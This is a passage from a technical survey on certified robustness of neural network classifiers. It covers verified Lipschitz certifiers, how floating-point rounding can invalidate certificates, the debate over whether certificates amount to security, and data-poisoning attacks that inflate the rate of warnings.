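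Tobler and colleagues then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. They proved that if the program certifies a prediction, the network assigns the same class to every input within δ of the original input. The program calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic does no unnoticed rounding.

Even with the bugs fixed, the original method would give too low a result if it stopped early, because it approaches a layer's true stretch factor from below. The replacement uses Gram iteration, which approaches the factor from above. It multiplies the layer's weight matrix by its own transpose, then does the same to the result several times. Each multiplication squares the largest stretch factor. The square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries is never less than that matrix's largest stretch factor, so taking further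 square roots to undo the squaring gives an upper bound for the original layer.

Take a layer that stretches one direction by 2 and leaves the other unchanged. The true factor is 2, and the original method starts from the vector (1, 1):

| Rounds | Original method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

The verified certifier produced these results, where Fashion MNIST is a collection of small images of clothing:

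| Image set | δ (L₂) | Clean accuracy | Verified | Time to calculate the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The program calculates the bounds once per network, before deployment, and then takes about 8 milliseconds to certify each prediction. Verified accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points lower than with the original code on the same networks.

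The larger limitation is that the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. At almost the same distance on CIFAR-10, LipNeXt reached a verified accuracy of 81.7%, with a far larger network and generated training images. The proof also relies on a few standard mathematical facts that Dafny does not check. Most importantly, it assumes that the network calculates with real numbers, which no deployed network does.

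A perfect certifier can also analyse the wrong network. Developers often train a network in one program, export it to a standard file format and verify the exported version. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that an export may record only the operations of one run and so miss steps that other inputs would trigger. If the exported version treats the edges of an image differently, a certificate that is valid for that version may not hold for the network in use.

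TorchLean addresses this by using a single definition of the network, written in the proof-checking language Lean, for both running and verifying it. It accepts a certificate from another tool only after checking the certificate against that definition. The proofs still do not cover the fast code that runs on graphics processors.

A verifier fault can be worse for a guaranteed enforcer than for a certified one, because a single wrong answer invalidates the guarantee for the whole model. The incorrect results in the 2026 competition suggest that this risk is real. Checking the finished model with a second, independent verifier reduces the risk. Architectural guarantees are less exposed, since a few lines of code can confirm, for example, that a network has no negative weights.

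### Rounding

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart. If a network adds 0.3 to 1,000,000, the result is rounded to 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting 1,000,000 then leaves 0.3125. If a certificate depends on a gap of 0.01 between two scores, this error of 0.0125 can make it false.

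The order of operations also affects the result. In the 64-bit floating-point format, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. Reordering it as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a change in the order of calculation can invalidate a proof even when the verifier handles its own rounding carefully. A verifier that uses intervals and calculates in one order can prove that a result is exactly 1, while a deployed network that uses another order gets 0. Parallel hardware may even change the order from one run to the next. Verifying with exact fractions does not help, because the deployed network still performs a different calculation. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculation and change their behaviour in response. All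 the verifiers they tested failed to account for this.

Rounding can make a Lipschitz certificate false, even though the certificate relies on a cautious bound. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the three image networks from his work with Tobler and Syeda. With freely chosen inputs, he found false certificates only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the normal distances, he looked for ordinary digital images that would refute the test images' certificates and found none.

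The result changed when he altered the networks' weights to add a large constant to every output of the last hidden layer and cancel it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In floating point, cancelling the large numbers leaves rounding errors.

The alteration lowered the MNIST network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within δ that the network put in another class. Similar changes led to 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of all CIFAR-10 certificates. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples. The certifier's proof was correct, but it assumed exact arithmetic, and that assumption did not hold.

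A larger Lipschitz constant would not fix this. Rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no constant multiple of the distance covers it. Murray therefore keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds two allowances:

certificate, if gap > L·δ + E₁ + E₂

The gap is the predicted class's score minus a rival class's score, and L bounds how fast it can change in exact arithmetic. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the computed gap at the input x, and E₂ bounds that error at every input within δ of x. The proof goes from the computed gap at x to the exact gap there, then to the exact gap at a nearby input, and finally to the computed gap at that input. The condition must hold for every rival class.

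Suppose the gap is 2.0, L is 5 and δ is 0.3, so L·δ is 1.5. If both allowances are 0.1, the total is 1.7, which is less than the gap, so the system issues a certificate. If both are 0.3, the total is 2.1, which exceeds the gap, so the system issues a warning, even though 1.5 would have passed the check for exact arithmetic.

The allowances cover any order of summation under the usual floating-point rules. The procedure also confirms that no number becomes too large for the format. It rejected every false certificate Murray had found and certified nothing on the altered networks at the normal distances.

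The share of test inputs that received a certificate varied for the unaltered networks, as the table shows. HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 measurements per example, and the EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

| Dataset | δ (L₂) | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
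| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

The last column's measurements come from running the network a second time in the more precise 64-bit format, which gives a tighter limit on the rounding error. Murray intends the extra run for tests before deployment, so the second-to-last column is a better guide to a live system.

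CIFAR-10 lost far more certificates than the other datasets. Its images contain more numbers, so the input vectors are longer and the rounding allowances larger. δ is also smaller, so these allowances are large relative to L·δ. Network size does not explain the loss, because the network for 62 EMNIST classes has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and lost only about one percentage point.

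The main alternative verifier, ERAN, adds an allowance for rounding at each multiplication in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the layers. On CIFAR-10, its verified accuracy fell from 41.3% to 3.0% once it included rounding, even though Murray had set it up to undercount rounding. The verified accuracy of Murray's method fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, or to 27.5% with measurements. Murray's method was also much faster, taking 2 to 8 milliseconds per input without measurements. Calculating the stretch factors for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds, because Murray replaced most of the exact fractions with 64-bit numbers and tracked the rounding error.

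The method does not yet cover the hardware and formats that many large networks use. It certifies nothing in the 16-bit format and does not model specialised accelerators that combine several operations into one. Murray proved the mathematics in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The earlier certifier has verified code but ignores rounding in the network. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, as another possible solution because its rounding error has a known limit.

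Rounding can also break the rules that guaranteed enforcers impose. For example, if two outputs must add up to at most 0.3, a correction layer might return 0.1 and 0.2. As 64-bit floating-point numbers, these add up to slightly more than the stored value of 0.3. Setting the limit slightly lower solves the problem if the designer knows how large the rounding error can be.

Networks with only non-negative weights are an exception. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, although it may make them equal. Such a network therefore stays monotone in floating point, provided it always performs the operations in the same order and no number becomes too large to represent.

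### The property and the threat

A proof covers only the property it states, even if the software is flawless and the arithmetic is exact. Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) that researchers present robustness certificates as security guarantees when the certificates are much narrower, and that this can leave users less safe. Two years earlier, Mangal and colleagues had defended certification, arguing that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement for using models where security is critical.

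Whether an adversarial example can receive a certificate depends on how far the attacker may change the input. Mangal and colleagues assume a change of at most δ and prove that an input with a certificate is not an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues allow larger changes and state that adversarial examples can receive certificates, since the certificate for a changed input need not cover the original. They accept that a certificate rules out a change of class by an attacker who stays within the certified distance. The mathematics is therefore not in dispute, but it matters a great deal whether real attackers stay within δ.

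Many attackers have no reason to keep their changes within the certified distance. Mangal and colleagues list attacks with special glasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a car misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. These attacks change a small part of the image a lot. A white patch of four by four pixels on a black background is an L₂ change of 4, while GloRo's MNIST certificates covered changes only up to 1.58. Rotating an image by a few degrees can also produce a large L₂ change, though a person would hardly notice it.

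Mangal and colleagues reply that nobody can formally specify which images look alike to people. If a second network judged the similarity, an attacker could try to fool both networks at once. Defining similarity as a small distance at least permits a proof, and researchers can extend the approach to rotations, for example, by limiting the angle instead of the change in each pixel.

This explains why researchers use δ, but attackers can still exceed it. The argument for a minimum requirement is stronger, because a model that classifies a normal photograph differently after an invisible change has a weakness, whatever other attacks exist. Meeting the requirement removes that weakness but doesn't make the model secure, so both papers can be right about what certificates prove.

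A certificate rules out attacks within δ, as Cullen and colleagues accept, but the absence of one may only mean that the procedure failed to find a proof that exists. They therefore go too far when they suggest that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information for users.

Another objection is that certificates show attackers where no adversarial examples exist, which narrows their search. One proposed remedy is to give only trusted users access to the certificates. Restricting access matters most when attackers cannot see the model's weights, since anyone who has the weights can calculate the certificates. A system can also reveal less by reporting only whether a prediction passed at a fixed δ, not the full certified distance.

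Cullen and colleagues are mainly concerned about how people will react to certificates. A company that believes its model is "certifiably robust" may neglect other defences. They agree in principle that partial protection is better than none, but think complacency is likely to outweigh the benefit. They draw a comparison with differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, where critics have warned that formal guarantees can turn into advertising. They do not present a study of people using certified models. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that few practitioners have adopted certified defences and that the practical impact of the research is unclear. Whether certificates make deployed systems safer is therefore still an open empirical question.

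Stating the property along with the certificate is a partial remedy. "No change of up to 2/255 per colour value alters this class" is harder to misread than "certified robust". Users also need to know what the distance means for their data. Cullen and colleagues note that a certified distance of 2 might include every other image in one dataset and none in another. Developers can then compare the property with the attacks they expect, and keep other defences for attacks it does not cover.

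A model can still discriminate even when a fairness guarantee holds for every possible applicant. For example, an enforcer may guarantee that changing an applicant's recorded race moves the score by at most ε. This does not limit the effect of the applicant's postcode, which may reveal their race.

### Attacks that trigger warnings

A system can fail even if all its certificates are true, because it may issue too few of them. Lorenz and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause this by tampering with the training data. Adding 1% of poisoned data reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points on inputs prepared by the attacker. On ordinary test data, the models stayed close to their normal accuracy and share of certified predictions, so a routine evaluation before deployment would probably not have revealed the problem.

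The attack produces no false certificates, but it sends more inputs to the fallback. If the share of inputs that trigger warnings rises from 5% to 95% and a person reviews each of them, the average time per input rises from 51 to 951 times that of the model alone. In the earlier example of a 95% accurate model with a 60% accurate fallback, overall accuracy would fall from about 93% to 62%.

For the app store that sends uncertified programs to human reviewers, such a surge could delay updates for everyone.

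An attacker who cannot influence training can do a weaker version of the same thing. Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can make a model less useful by causing checks to fail, for example by moving inputs closer to a class boundary. Training the model to keep ordinary inputs far from the boundaries makes this harder.

Lorenz and colleagues tried adapting existing defences against tampering with training data, but these had little or no effect, so they call for new ones. Until then, developers can check where their data and any purchased models come from. Operators can compare the share of warnings in use with the share in testing, since a sudden rise is easy to detect. They can also plan the fallback for a surge rather than the average load, although one that relies on people is hard to expand quickly.

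A guaranteed enforcer issues no warnings, so this attack does not affect it, although poisoned data can still make its predictions less accurate. The attack can apply, however, if the model's owners also use it to certify individual predictions. For example, SMiLE's recogniser of handwritten zeros always satisfies its limit on how far scores can change, but an attacker could try to push many scores into the band where the system issues warnings.
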